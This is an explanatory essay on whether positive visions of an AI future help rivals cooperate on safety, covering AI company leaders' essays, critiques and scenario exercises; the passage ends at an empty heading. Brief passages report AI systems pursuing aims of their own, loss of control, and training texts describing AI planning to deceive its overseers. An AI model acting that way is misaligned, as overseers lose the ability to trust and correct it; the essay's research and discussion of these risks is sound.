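# Positive visions of an AI-transformed future: do they help people cooperate on safety?

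## What is a positive vision of the AI future, and what is it supposed to do?

A positive vision of the AI future describes a world with advanced artificial intelligence that its author thinks is worth aiming for. Company heads, academics, novelists and campaigners have written them. Many of these writers believe that the people who build and govern AI will not cooperate on making it safe until they share some picture of the good future it should lead to. If they are right, essays and stories about the future are tools for AI safety, along with laws, treaties and technical research.

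The visions concern two kinds of AI that developers are trying to build. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people can do. Superintelligence means AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field. Neither term has a settled boundary. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, sets the bar for superintelligence at a system more capable than large organisations of humans. It lists, among the achievements of existing systems, converting a 500,000-line program from one programming language to another in under two weeks. It also says that within a decade AGI went from far-fetched speculation to a concrete target for many of the largest AI organisations. Some companies already treat AGI as a step towards superintelligence. According to *Pathways to AGI* (2026), Microsoft speaks of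 "Humanist Superintelligence", and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, increasingly names superintelligence as the goal.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and others compete for customers, investors and researchers. Governments, above all those of the United States and China, treat a lead in AI as a source of national power. This competition discourages caution. A company that tests a model for an extra six months may fall behind a rival that does not, and a government that restrains its own developers may worry that other governments will not follow. According to *Pathways to AGI*, commercial competition shapes disclosure, the pace of deployment and safety commitments, among other things.

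### Visions, forecasts, plans and blueprints

A forecast is a claim about what will happen, whether or not it is good or anyone wants it. Genewein and colleagues forecast the growth of effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for software efficiency. They estimate that each year hardware gives about 1.5 times as much computation per dollar, spending on hardware grows about 2.5 times, and algorithms become about three times as efficient. Multiplying these gives 11.25, which they round down to a tenfold increase a year. Ten more years at that rate would mean ten billion times as much effective compute.

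In *Positive Visions for AI*, Rudolf Laine and Florence Hinder (2024) describe a future in which AI handles everybody's tax returns and parcel disputes, every person has expert advisers and a private tutor, and a universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone) leaves people free to spend their days on friendship, art and sport. This is a vision rather than a prediction, and Laine and Hinder discuss at length the ways it might not come about.

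A plan assigns steps to people who can take them. In *We Need Positive Visions for AI Grounded in Wellbeing* (The Gradient, 2024), Joel Lehman and Amanda Ngo outline a plan for AI researchers to work out where we want to go, measure how AI affects people's wellbeing, train models that can support it, and deploy them to that end. A blueprint is more ambitious than any of these. It is a fixed design for a whole society that political action is meant to carry out. The classic example is the city in Plato's *Republic*, where rulers, soldiers and producers are each confined to their own work. The philosopher Karl Popper thought that attempts to put such designs into practice end in coercion.

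In practice the categories overlap. Véliz (2026), in *The Future Doesn’t Get Predicted*, points out that a prediction is never a fact, and advises readers to ask who gains when others believe it. An executive who forecasts universal prosperity is also inviting investors and voters to want it. Visions often lack the steps that would make them plans. *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures* (2026), a survey posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, finds that most visions describe where humanity ends up but skip the dangerous transition, when AI is advancing, institutions for coordination are incomplete and it is undecided who will hold power.

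### The argument for a shared vision

Advocates of positive visions tend to make their case in pieces. Assembled, it runs like this:

1. Companies, governments and voters decide what to do about AI according to where they think it is heading.
2. Safety measures cost something now, and they pay off only in a future that people can picture.
3. Fear alone motivates people poorly, or it divides them.
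4. Cooperation on safety therefore needs a shared picture of the goal.

Expectations plainly drive decisions, but they are different from aims, and the argument conflates the two. A company whose directors are convinced that a rival will reach AGI first may cut its testing short, whatever future they want. To change what such a company does, a vision would have to change what its directors expect, particularly what they expect the rival to do.

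Safety also costs money, and *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes paying for it as a collective action problem: each company gains if it leaves the expense to others, shareholders press managers to cut corners, and one developer's strong security protects little if competitors release vulnerable systems. Government safety requirements can also be short-lived. A 2023 order required companies building powerful models in the United States to share safety details with the government, but the requirement ended when the administration changed.

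All this supports the claim that safety requires sacrifices now, but it also casts doubt on the conclusion. *The AI Risk Spectrum* describes the problem as persisting even when every party agrees that a measure would benefit them all. If agreement on the benefit is not enough to solve the problem, a more attractive picture of the benefit may not be enough either. It is also not obvious that people must picture a flourishing future before they will make sacrifices for protection, since householders buy smoke alarms thinking only of fire.

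Much of the case also depends on the effects of fear, about which the public appeals mostly offer impressions. The philosopher Samuel McKee, in *Our culture needs to defeat dystopia*, describes a younger generation paralysed by despair; the forum survey makes the more modest claim that thinking too much about catastrophe can be paralysing for some. Kendall-Taylor (2026), in *Better AI Starts With Better Framing of AI*, draws instead on research by the FrameWorks Institute, which Kendall-Taylor runs and which has studied how Americans think about AI since 2022. Its researchers find two common mindsets, utopian progress and unavoidable apocalypse. Both make the outcome look inevitable, so both discourage people from trying to change it. Kendall-Taylor's remedy is to remind the public that human beings make these products and that lawmakers can regulate them. On this account, people lack a sense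 of control, and a vision of a paradise that arrives by itself would not give them one any more than a vision of doom would.

How much evidence the conclusion needs depends on how strongly one states it. In the strong version, cooperation is impossible without a shared vision. The security technologist Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders come close to this in the last line of an appeal to scientists: "we cannot create a positive future without a vision of what it looks like." In the weak version, a shared vision helps. One clear case of rivals who cooperated out of fear, with no common goal beyond avoiding disaster, would refute the strong version. Assessing the weak version would take more than one case, because it requires judging how much a vision helps, what harm it might do, and whether the same effort would achieve more if spent on inspections or treaties.

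The strong version is also hard to satisfy because it requires the vision to be shared. *The Stories We Govern By* (2025) compares the futures described by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which warns that advanced AI could kill everyone. MIRI puts survival first because any better future depends on it. Andreessen looks forward to an upward spiral of intelligence, energy and abundance, as long as regulators don't interfere. DAIR wants technology to serve marginalised communities, and wants people to refuse harmful systems even when engineers can build them. Cooperation might never begin if these three first had to agree on what a good life is.

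*Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures* draws the general lesson that people agree more easily on what counts as disaster than on what counts as flourishing. That seems right for extinction or mass suffering. But people who agree on what counts as disaster may not agree on whether AI could cause it. MIRI and Andreessen disagree about whether advanced AI threatens human survival at all, at least as sharply as they disagree about the goal.

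### Coordination, motivation and guidance

Advocates want positive visions to serve three purposes, and success at one is no evidence of success at another. Much of the confusion in this debate comes from asking whether visions "work" without saying which purpose is meant.

One purpose of a positive vision is to help rivals coordinate. A developer may be willing to slow down if its competitors do, but it needs some reason to expect that they will. A vision that they all accept, and that each knows the others accept, might provide that reason. Testing this requires evidence about how competitors behave towards one another, not about whether readers find the vision moving.

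A positive vision is also supposed to motivate individuals, making them more willing to work on safety, vote for it, pay for it or stay with it when progress is slow. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has said that people need hope as well as fear.

The third is guidance, or help in choosing between measures. Laws and research programmes that all reduce some risk may lead to very different societies, and "not a catastrophe" describes an enormous range of futures, so a list of things to avoid is not enough to choose between them. The philosopher William MacAskill has called for a "north star" for this reason. *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (2026) describes a small-scale example. Workshop organisers asked participants to picture the world they wanted to live in ten years on, then reason backwards to the forms of openness, governance and design that could bring it about, a technique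 called backcasting. Participants pictured shared prosperity, with power more widely spread and AI systems run as a digital commons, and concluded that developers should open up every layer of the technology and answer to the public for it. But the organisers had asked about openness, so participants were likely to conclude that a good future depended on it. A group that began from national security might have pictured much the same prosperity and reasoned back to closed models.

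A vision that serves one of these purposes well may serve another badly. A vision needs detail to guide policy, because a vague one fits almost any policy, but rivals can more easily agree on a vision that leaves out the contentious details. A vision that motivates people can also make coordination harder. In *Technoprogressivism as 21st-Century Social Democracy*, the sociologist James Hughes (2026) asks the democratic left for a bold, forward-looking vision in order to "disempower the tech elites" and "defeat technofascism". Such a vision might well rouse Hughes's allies, but it could hardly serve as common ground with the executives whose cooperation on safety the central argument is meant to secure.

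### Who asks for positive visions, and of whom

The calls for positive visions sound alike, but they address different people and ask them for different things.

Schneier and Sanders (2025), in *Scientists Need a Positive Vision for AI*, write for researchers outside the AI industry. They cite a 2023 Arizona State University survey of 232 scientists, in which concern about generative AI in daily life outweighed excitement by nearly three to one. They share much of that concern, listing harms that include deepfakes and the exploitation of data workers, but they worry that scientists who regard AI as a lost cause will not help steer it. They ask their colleagues to reform the industry, document and resist harmful uses, put AI to good use themselves, and prepare universities and democratic institutions for its effects. Their positive vision consists mostly of present-day examples, such as translation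 for neglected languages and the prediction of protein structures.

In support, Schneier and Sanders compare AI with climate change, where many people have argued that action depends on setting out a path to a good outcome. The comparison is suggestive, but in climate policy the attractive future and the protective measure are largely the same thing, since a country that builds cheap clean power is already cutting its emissions. In AI they can be different. A reader who wants the cures and abundance that AI might bring may conclude that developers should hurry.

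Lehman and Ngo address the people who build AI, and argue mainly that a positive vision can guide their work. They doubt that "mitigating harms" is enough, because a transformative technology changes the institutions it enters. A school, for example, can ban AI from student essays or use it to raise graduation rates, but neither settles what schooling is for once the world its pupils will enter has changed. Lehman and Ngo concede that nobody has a settled theory of wellbeing, but they think people agree enough on its ingredients, such as close relationships, meaningful work and a sense of growth, for engineers to start measuring how AI affects these.

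They concede that they do not expect a global consensus on what institutions are for, but they consider one unnecessary because different communities could adapt AI systems to their own values. In an interview with Daniel Filan (2025), who hosts a podcast on AI safety, Lehman also described the exercise as "putting aside the market dynamics" that make a good design hard to realise. That is a reasonable way to start designing a better dating app or tutoring system, but those dynamics are most of what needs explaining about rivalry between developers.

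Stephen Cave, who directs a Cambridge research centre on the future of intelligence, asks what transformations society wants from AGI. In *Principles for a New Utopianism*, Cave (2026) argues that averting apocalypse is not enough and proposes a pragmatic utopianism of "humility and hope" that learns from the turmoil of the twentieth century. The essay was published by the DeepMind Institute, which belongs to one of the companies racing to build AGI. McKee turns to filmmakers, writers and educators, and cites the Apollo programme, which drew record numbers of young people into science and engineering. But Apollo is an odd precedent for cooperation, since the United States undertook it to beat the Soviet Union.

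Laine and Hinder come closest to the argument about cooperation. They think people in AI safety have stopped describing the benefits of AI, some because they are preoccupied with extinction and others because they don't want to look eccentric to policymakers. They also fear that warnings can help cause what they warn about. They note that Altman has credited Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known person warning of AI catastrophe, with sparking Altman's interest in the field. And because language models learn from what people write, a model trained on stories of treacherous AI might behave the same way. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) has since reported an effect of this kind. Its synthetic training texts include a mock news article about AI systems considering a plan to deceive their human overseers. If the effect holds for the largest models, it is a reason to write hopeful stories even if no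 person acts differently after reading them.

Laine and Hinder say only at the end that humanity needs a compelling vision so that people can "work together", and they do not explain how a vision would lead to cooperation. In the future they describe, AI agents negotiate on behalf of individuals and governments, find compromises that people would have missed and make agreements easier to enforce. Cooperation in that future is a benefit of advanced AI, and the developers competing today would have to cooperate without that help.

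## What futures do the AI companies describe?

Since 2021, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft's AI division and Google DeepMind have described, in essays or interviews, the good they expect advanced AI to do. These are the rivals whose cooperation on safety is in question, and their visions show how much they already agree on and where they disagree.

### A century of medicine in ten years

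*Machines of Loving Grace*, an October 2024 essay by Amodei, who heads one of the competing companies, contains the most detailed vision. Amodei had said little about the benefits of AI because he thought market forces would deliver many of them anyway, whereas work on the risks could change the outcome. He also thought that companies sound like propagandists when they praise their own technology, and that talk of uploaded minds and space travel puts most readers off. He disliked AI leaders who talk like prophets. He wrote the essay anyway to argue for a shared vision. He thinks people need "something we're fighting for", an outcome that leaves everyone better off and gets them to "rise above their squabbles".

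Amodei uses "powerful AI" to mean a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, can work alone for days or weeks, and runs as millions of copies at ten to a hundred times human speed. He calls it a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". These systems would still have to wait for cells to grow, collect data that nobody has yet, and work within the limits of physics and the law. Amodei therefore considers how much extra intelligence would help in each field.

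Amodei thinks powerful AI would help a great deal in biology. A few tools and techniques, such as gene editing and genome sequencing, arguably drive more than half of all progress, and researchers find roughly one a year. The same people often find several, which suggests that skill matters more than luck. Some discoveries could have come much earlier. Biologists knew in the 1980s of the bacterial immune system behind CRISPR gene editing, but took another 25 years to turn it into a tool. Many of the discoveries also don't depend on one another, so many able researchers could pursue them at once. Amodei concludes that powerful AI could speed up these discoveries at least tenfold, which would fit 50 to 100 years of progress into five to ten. He calls this the "compressed 21st century". He is open to the idea that the same five to ten years could bring 1,000 years of progress, but very sceptical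 that a single year could bring 100, because experiments take time and some must follow others.

Amodei guesses that in that decade medicine could prevent or treat nearly all natural infectious disease, cut cancer cases and deaths by 95% or more, prevent Alzheimer's and cure most mental illness. The human lifespan might double to 150 years. These medical forecasts depend on the tenfold speed-up, which he says is also a guess.

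He is less confident about poverty, because corruption and weak institutions are harder to solve with intelligence than laboratory problems are. His "dream scenario" is growth of 20% a year in developing countries, with half coming from economic decisions made with AI and half from the spread of new technology. He writes that this would raise sub-Saharan Africa's GDP per person from about $2,000 to China's current level in five to ten years. At that rate, $2,000 becomes about $5,000 after five years and $12,400 after ten, so only the ten-year figure is close to China's level of roughly $13,000.

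Amodei relies on markets and voters to share the gains within rich countries, and on companies, governments and charities to bring them to poor ones. He guesses that about half of the health benefits could reach even the poorest countries within five to ten years. He offers much less on work. He expects AI eventually to become so cheap and capable that the present economic system stops making sense, and thinks a universal basic income would probably be only a small part of the answer. The vision is therefore much more precise about disease than about income, where far more people disagree on the goal.

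### A plan for one side to win

Amodei sees no strong reason to think that AI favours peace or democracy. Autocrats can use it for propaganda and surveillance, so he thinks democracies will have to fight for a good outcome. He proposes an "entente", a coalition of democracies that would secure its supply of advanced chips, build powerful AI quickly, and block or delay its adversaries' access to chips. The coalition would use AI to gain military superiority and would share AI's benefits with any country that supported its strategy, until even its worst adversaries found it better to accept the bargain than to keep competing. He hopes this would lead to an "eternal 1991", named after the year the Soviet Union collapsed, in which democracies stay dominant permanently.

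The essay's vision thus unites some actors against others. Democratic governments and their companies are supposed to set aside their disputes, while authoritarian governments are supposed to lose, though any that gave in would share in the cures and the growth. But a leader in Beijing who believed the essay would have good reason to build chips at home and hurry, because it describes how much power the winner will have. The vision could therefore make cooperation easier within the democratic coalition but harder with China, the country whose cooperation matters most.

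### What changed in 2026

Amodei's 2024 essay assumed that everything went right. In January 2026, he published *The Adolescence of Technology*, which warns of AI systems that pursue aims of their own, terrorists who use AI to cause mass destruction, rulers or companies that use it to seize power, mass unemployment alongside extreme wealth, and the side effects of very rapid change. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, recommended the essay more for its remedies than for its warnings.

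Dario Amodei now lists AI companies among the actors who might seize power, ranking them after the Chinese Communist Party, democratic governments and undemocratic states with large data centres. He repeats a prediction that AI could displace half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. He also calls for progressive taxation, possibly aimed at AI companies, and reports that Anthropic's founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth.

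Amodei's essay gives an example of the cooperation problem. Anthropic runs classifiers, programs that detect and block help with biological weapons, and for some models they account for close to 5% of the cost of answering users. A competitor can save that money by not running them. Amodei worries about a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company does better by dropping its classifiers whatever the others do, though all would be better off if none did. He thinks voluntary standards and outside testing may help, but that defence against biological weapons may ultimately require government action. Although he had written an inspiring picture of the future himself, he does not suggest that having one would lead his competitors to keep their classifiers.

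He does not expect a shared vision to bring governments together either. He is sceptical of most international cooperation on AI. He sees some chance of worldwide restraint on biological weapons, but he attributes it to a shared fear, since even dictatorships do not want massive bioterrorist attacks. He also considers the possibility that autocracy may be unacceptable as a form of government once powerful AI exists, which would exclude China's present rulers from the good future.

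Amodei calls stopping AI development, or even slowing it substantially, untenable. If one company stopped, others would build the technology nearly as fast, and if all the democracies stopped, authoritarian governments would carry on. He would instead deny those governments chips for a few years, so that democracies could use their lead to build AI more carefully, with common legal rules for their companies. This depends on those in the lead choosing to be more careful. Amodei himself gives a reason to doubt that they will, writing that AI can earn trillions of dollars a year and that so much money makes even the simplest restraints hard to impose.

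In June 2026, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed more specific rules, using aviation safety as a model. Independent testers would examine the most powerful AI models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the others worse. The government could block a model that posed an unacceptable risk. Workers who had to take lower-paid jobs would receive insurance payments. If AI permanently reduced the demand for labour, a large part of the workforce might need long-term income support. Taxes on companies or capital gains could fund it. A companion page from Anthropic, also titled *Policy on the AI Exponential*, presents the testing and economic proposals as two separate frameworks.

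In his new essay, Amodei again proposes a coalition of democracies, but in gentler terms. Each member would keep full authority over its own affairs, less natural allies could join by meeting the coalition's standards, and ideally the whole world would belong. Adversaries would still be denied advanced chips, and members would have to reject AI-powered repression. The Decoder's title, *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, is fair because the essay combines mutual defence, shared technology and a closed supply chain.

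### Altman's fund, and the missing number

Altman has written more about money than about geopolitics. In *Moore's Law for Everything* (2021), he proposed that the United States tax the value of large companies and privately owned land at 2.5% a year, put the proceeds into a national fund and pay every adult a share. He estimated that each adult might receive about $13,500 a year within a decade.

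In *The Intelligence Age* (September 2024), Sam Altman argued that abundant chips and energy would make AI cheap enough for everyone, while scarcity would make it a tool of the rich and a cause of wars. In *The Gentle Singularity* (June 2025), he proposed first solving alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to act on what people really want over the long term. The next step would be to make superintelligence cheap and widely available without letting any person, company or country hold too much of it. Users would have a lot of freedom within broad limits, which society would somehow have to agree on.

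Redistribution returned as a theme in April 2026, when OpenAI published *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026). The paper offers "people-first" ideas for the approach to superintelligence and invites readers to refine, challenge or choose among them through the democratic process. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Suggests Electric Grid, Safety Net Spending in AI Era* (2026), the 13-page paper proposes a public wealth fund, welfare programmes that respond quickly to upheaval and faster work on the electricity grid. The news report *OpenAI Unveils New Deal Blueprint for Superintelligence* also describes a proposed "robot tax" on companies that cut costs by replacing workers. Outlook Business' *OpenAI Backs 32-Hour Workweeks and Portable Benefits in New Policy Paper* lists further proposals, including shorter working weeks, benefits that workers keep when they change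 jobs, a "right to AI" for schools, and data centres that pay for their own energy.

An unsigned commentary, Mentat's *The robot tax, rebranded*, describes all this as Altman's 2021 plan with the 2.5% tax rate removed. The rate matters if a vision is to guide choices, because voters can hardly argue about whether a fund is too big or too small without knowing its size. At 2.5%, a company worth $1 trillion would hand over shares worth $25 billion in a year. OpenAI has, however, put figures on its support for further research, offering grants of up to $100,000 and up to $1 million in credits for using its models. By June 2026 it had received more than 400 responses.

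The first general principle in OpenAI's *Public policy* is to resist the potential for AI to concentrate power in the hands of a few, a group that could include OpenAI itself.

### Zuckerberg, Suleyman and Hassabis

Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, wants individuals to direct AI. In *Personal Superintelligence*, a July 2025 letter, he promises everyone an AI that knows them well and helps them pursue their own goals, often through glasses that pick up what the wearer sees and hears. He contrasts this with companies that would automate all valuable work under central control and leave humanity living on handouts. People would benefit by using their assistants, and he proposes no tax or fund to share the gains. He says little about the transition, except that the rest of the decade will probably decide which path society takes and that Meta must be careful about which models it releases openly.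 Individuals' control would still depend on Meta, which would build the assistants and could change or withdraw them.

Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft proposes limiting the AI itself. *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (November 2025) describes systems that excel at particular problems, such as diagnosing disease, and stay within limits that people set. Suleyman rejects a race to AGI. The gains would arrive as services, including cheap AI companions, expert medical advice and plentiful clean energy. This vision would require a good deal of cooperation among competitors, because a company that holds its systems back will lose ground unless others do the same.

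Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind speaks of "radical abundance". In interviews during 2025, he described AI that cures diseases and finds new sources of energy, and treated the fair sharing of the results as a political question that engineers cannot settle. For the transition, he has suggested an international research centre like CERN, the European physics laboratory, and international inspectors like those who monitor nuclear programmes. Rivals of the United States could accept this more easily than a coalition formed to defeat them, but governments would first have to build these institutions.

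All five leaders imagine better medicine and much greater prosperity, but they have no shared answer to who should be in charge. Their companies are racing one another, which suggests that agreeing on the benefits doesn't produce cooperation by itself. An advocate of positive visions could reply that the visions should also cover who controls advanced AI. That would be more useful, but rivals who agreed on control would already have settled most of the questions a treaty would need to address.

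### How a promise helps itself come true

Visions can also change the future by attracting resources. *The Compulsory Imaginary* (Barkett, 2026) applies two ideas from sociology that explain how to the company essays. One is the sociotechnical imaginary, Sheila Jasanoff and Sang-Hyun Kim's term for "collectively held, institutionally stabilized, and publicly performed visions of desirable futures" that people expect science and technology to bring about. They were thinking mainly of states, such as the United States, which promoted nuclear power through its "Atoms for Peace" programme, and South Korea, which built a vision of national development around nuclear energy. An imaginary includes a view of how people ought to live, and once institutions have absorbed it, people stop thinking of alternatives.

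The sociology of expectations studies the promises that build such a vision. When a company promises a technology, it attracts investors, recruits and political goodwill, which make the technology more likely to work. Each success then makes the next promise easier to believe. O'Sullivan, in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, describes this cycle in AI: investors invest because AGI seems near, researchers join the companies because the future seems to be happening there, and governments delay regulation to avoid holding back their own countries' companies. Other kinds of AI research then run short of money and people.

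The cycle helps some parts of a vision more than others. Investors will pay for powerful AI because they hope to profit from it, but they have no such reason to pay for a generous wealth fund, which would take some of that profit. Without intervention, the process could produce the data centre Amodei describes but not the income support.

Barkett compares *The Intelligence Age* with *Machines of Loving Grace*, using close reading and critical discourse analysis, a method that examines how wording creates or hides authority. Altman wrote roughly a thousand confident words and Amodei roughly ten thousand hedged ones, but Barkett finds four moves in both:

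- Self-exemption: the writer disowns the prophet's role and then takes it up. Amodei criticises leaders who act like "a prophet leading their people to salvation", and goes on to predict a doubled lifespan.
- Teleological naturalization: the writer presents AI as the next stage of history, which nobody chose. Altman moves from the Stone Age through farming and industry to the "Intelligence Age", and sums up years of disputed research and investment as "deep learning worked".
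- Qualified acknowledgment: the writer admits a risk and lets the optimism absorb it. Altman grants that jobs will change, then remarks that nobody today wishes to be a lamplighter.
- Implicit indispensability: the company seems essential to the good future, but its commercial interests go unmentioned. The word "we" slides from humanity to the developers and back.

Barkett argues that two competitors with reason to sound different would write so similarly only if their position pushed them to. A simpler explanation for at least some of the similarity is that Amodei and other founders of Anthropic came from OpenAI. Barkett concedes that coordination, imitation and market pressure may have contributed, and that no other company is in quite the same position to serve as a comparison.

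Barkett's reading also fits Altman better than Amodei. Barkett treats "eternal 1991" as a prediction that democracy will triumph permanently, and says that Amodei's concessions carry no real weight. But Amodei offers it as an optimistic possibility and writes that the triumph of liberal democracy is "perhaps not even likely". By 2026 Amodei was no longer silent about money either. He discusses Anthropic's margins and valuation and tells the public to watch companies like his. He still presents AI as inevitable, if anything more strongly than before, writing that the creation of powerful AI was probably inevitable from the moment humanity invented the transistor.

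Barkett also acknowledges that the study examines how the essays work as texts and does not measure how readers respond. It therefore does not show whether anyone believed Altman or Amodei, or whether the essays brought in money or changed a policy.

### The conflict of interest

O'Sullivan makes a harsher accusation, that forecasts of superintelligence are "politics masked as predictions". By warning of a danger that only experts can manage, company heads present themselves as humanity's reluctant guardians, a role that serves their interests because it calls for huge investment and little regulation. Meanwhile the public hears less about existing harms, such as the algorithmic surveillance of warehouse workers. O'Sullivan adds that researchers have been promising human-level AI "in a couple of decades" since the mid-twentieth century, which is soon enough to attract money but too far off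 for them to be held to the prediction.

The accusation applies to warnings as well as promises, so a company cannot answer it by talking about extinction instead of abundance. The history of missed dates is also a much weaker reason for doubt than it once was. In June 2026 Amodei could point to models that write most of the code at major AI companies and to Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model whose skill at cyberattacks had alarmed governments and banks. An executive with a motive to exaggerate may still be right, so readers need to check the forecast itself.

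Critics were also suspicious of OpenAI's policy paper. Salvaggio (2026), in *OpenAI’s New ‘Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age’ is a Policymercial*, pointed out that the paper appeared as OpenAI faced growing competition and prepared to sell shares to the public. Goldman (2026), in *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big*, reported that some critics saw the proposals as a cover for "regulatory nihilism". Noema's more sympathetic commentary, *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age*, agreed that company proposals deserve suspicion but found this one more visionary and comprehensive than anything public institutions had produced.

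One way to judge a company's sincerity is to ask whether its proposals would hurt its own business. Chip controls hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors, so Anthropic's support for them is weak evidence of its sincerity. Its support for compulsory testing is better evidence because a regulator could block Anthropic's own models, although a large company can bear the expense more easily than a small one. A public wealth fund could cost OpenAI a great deal or almost nothing, depending on the rate.

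There is also a case for companies publishing their visions, even self-serving ones. A company that doesn't state its aims still pursues them, but outsiders have nothing to compare its conduct with. Critics could notice the missing 2.5% only because Altman had once put it in writing. Amodei makes a similar argument about risk. He rejects the view that AI needs better marketing, and describes public concern in response to openness as "democratic accountability working as it should".

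Accountability also requires someone who can make a company answer for what it published, and an essay on a personal website gives no one that power. Barkett proposes forums where companies would have to appear as businesses with interests to defend, and where the people whose futures they describe would help write the descriptions. In the two 2024 essays, the world's poorest people are among the main beneficiaries, but they had no part in deciding what the benefits should be.

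## What do worldbuilding exercises and detailed scenarios add?

The company leaders could skip any year they found hard to imagine when they wrote their visions. That is harder to do in worldbuilding, the construction of a detailed and consistent imagined future. An author starts from a few fixed assumptions, writes a year-by-year timeline from the present to that future, adds scenes of ordinary life, and then checks that the parts fit together. If a character in 2045 lives comfortably without a job, the author has to explain in the timeline who started paying her and why.

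### Contests, courses and workshops

In 2022 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for safer AI, ran a worldbuilding contest. Entrants had to describe a 2045 in which AGI had existed for at least five years and the world was not a dystopia, and to supply a timeline and short stories about daily life. They could therefore explain how humanity survived AGI, but could not argue that survival was unlikely. The organisers hoped that the winning worlds would serve as detailed roadmaps and inspire real projects, according to the institute's *Envisioning Positive Futures with Technology*.

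The institute followed the contest with a screenwriting competition for television pilots set in a good future, a podcast about life in 2045, and a course that teaches people to design a world for 2035 and reason backwards from it. On its website *Tomorrow's AI* (2025), the institute presents 13 interactive scenarios, some with bad outcomes, and invites readers to decide which paths humanity should take.

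Other organisations have run similar exercises. In 2021, the World Economic Forum reported on workshops it had held about what a good economy might look like if machines could do most of today's work. In 2025, the Foresight Institute, a nonprofit whose Existential Hope programme promotes hopeful thinking about technology, published *AI Pathways*, which describes two futures. One relies on "Tool AI", advanced but controllable systems that speed up research without replacing people. The other follows "d/acc" (decentralised, democratic and defensive acceleration), in which developers prioritise technologies that protect people and spread power. Two good futures are more useful as a guide than one, because readers have to consider which measures would help in both and which would force a choice between them.

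It is much less clear whether any of this changes what people do. The Future of Life Institute calls hopeful stories a "compass and catalyst" and cites *Star Trek* as a series that sparked real innovation, but this is an anecdote, and there is no way to test whether the same innovation would have happened without the series. The AI scenario with the best claim to have reached people in power is the frightening *AI 2027* (2025), which ends in human extinction or an irreversible concentration of power. 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* reports that it drew millions of readers, including the American vice president, JD Vance. That readership shows only that a detailed story can get attention.

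### What most visions leave out

The forum survey *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures* groups visions of life after AGI into five overlapping clusters. In the abundance cluster, AI creates so much wealth, and makes bargains so easy to strike and enforce, that fighting over shares is no longer worthwhile. Liberal pluralists want communities with different values to live side by side, with everyone free to leave their own. Supporters of waypoint futures, such as MacAskill's viatopia, would put off permanent choices until people are better placed to make them. A cosmic bargain would reserve a limited part of the universe for humanity in a deal with more powerful AI successors. Under preference extrapolation, AI would work out what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer, and then help bring it about.

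Some of these visions specify an outcome, such as a cosmic bargain that permanently settles who gets what. Others specify a process, such as liberal pluralism, which settles only the rules under which communities keep making their own choices, so people who disagree about the good life could all accept it. But someone has to enforce the right to leave a community, perhaps against companies or states with far more capable AI than any court has. That right also can't extend to leaving the enforcer's own jurisdiction.

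Most of the visions, whether they specify a destination or a process, skip the dangerous transition, and the abundance cluster shows why this matters. Suppose two governments both believe that there will be plenty for everyone by 2045. Each may still want to be ahead in 2030, because whoever leads then might set the terms for sharing it. The survey calls this a "last scramble". A promise of later abundance does nothing to prevent it, and could even make it worse by making the lead more valuable.

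The survey also suggests that many disagreements about which future to want come from disagreements about facts. People who mainly fear that terrorists will misuse AI tend to accept more concentrated power, while people who mainly fear a permanent dictatorship want power dispersed. Both groups might want much the same life for their grandchildren. If so, evidence on whether defence can keep up with attack might settle their dispute, but a more attractive picture of that life would not.

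### Scenario scrutiny

The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI progress and wrote *AI 2027*, has proposed a test that exposes missing steps in a policy proposal. Someone proposing a policy tries to describe in concrete detail a plausible future in which it makes the world better. The group's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* argues that many proposals fail at this stage.

Some plans turn out to have little content when people try to turn them into stories. Someone who calls for "democratic, multinational development" of AGI may find that they have no idea who would do what. Other plans depend on a poor analogy. Governments have retrained workers after earlier waves of automation, but in a story where AI can do any office job and then helps researchers solve robotics, the writer has to say which jobs the retrained workers move into. Plans to beat China to AGI often stop at victory,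 so the writer has to decide what the United States does during the months before China catches up.

Another part of the test is whether every actor in the story is following its own interests. Two governments that sign a treaty while racing each other will probably look for ways out of it. In the team's own draft scenario, the United States and China agreed to pause. The team then realised that neither country could check that the other had paused, because much of the necessary technology did not exist. It added a crash programme to develop that technology, and also changed its advice on what governments should do now.

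This differs from ordinary scenario planning, in which people prepare for several futures they do not control. GO-Science, the British government's science office, used that method in *AI Scenarios 2030*. It combined six major uncertainties in different ways to produce five contrasting futures, and left out any action by the British government so that officials could try out policies in each. A prescriptive scenario already includes the policy, which makes the policy's consequences easier to follow but shows how it performs in only one world.

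A 2020 Brookings paper on how officials use scenarios warned that planners who rely on a single scenario are more likely to anchor on it, treating their first estimate as the basis for all later ones. The AI Futures Project acknowledges this danger and a related one: people judge events to be more likely when they can easily imagine them, so writing a detailed scenario can convince its own author that it is likely. The group recommends writing several scenarios and favouring policies that would work in many of them. It also describes the test as a minimum, meaning that passing it is not enough to justify adopting a plan, but adopting one that fails would be unwise.

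Daniel Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI researcher who runs the group, compares the practice with military war games. A scenario can reveal a flaw, but the people in charge still have to act on it. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that in a war game before the Battle of Midway in 1942, a Japanese officer playing the American side ambushed the Japanese fleet from the north and wrecked it. The planners dismissed the result because they believed the Americans did not know the fleet was coming, but the Americans did know and won the battle in much the same way.

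### Plan A, year by year

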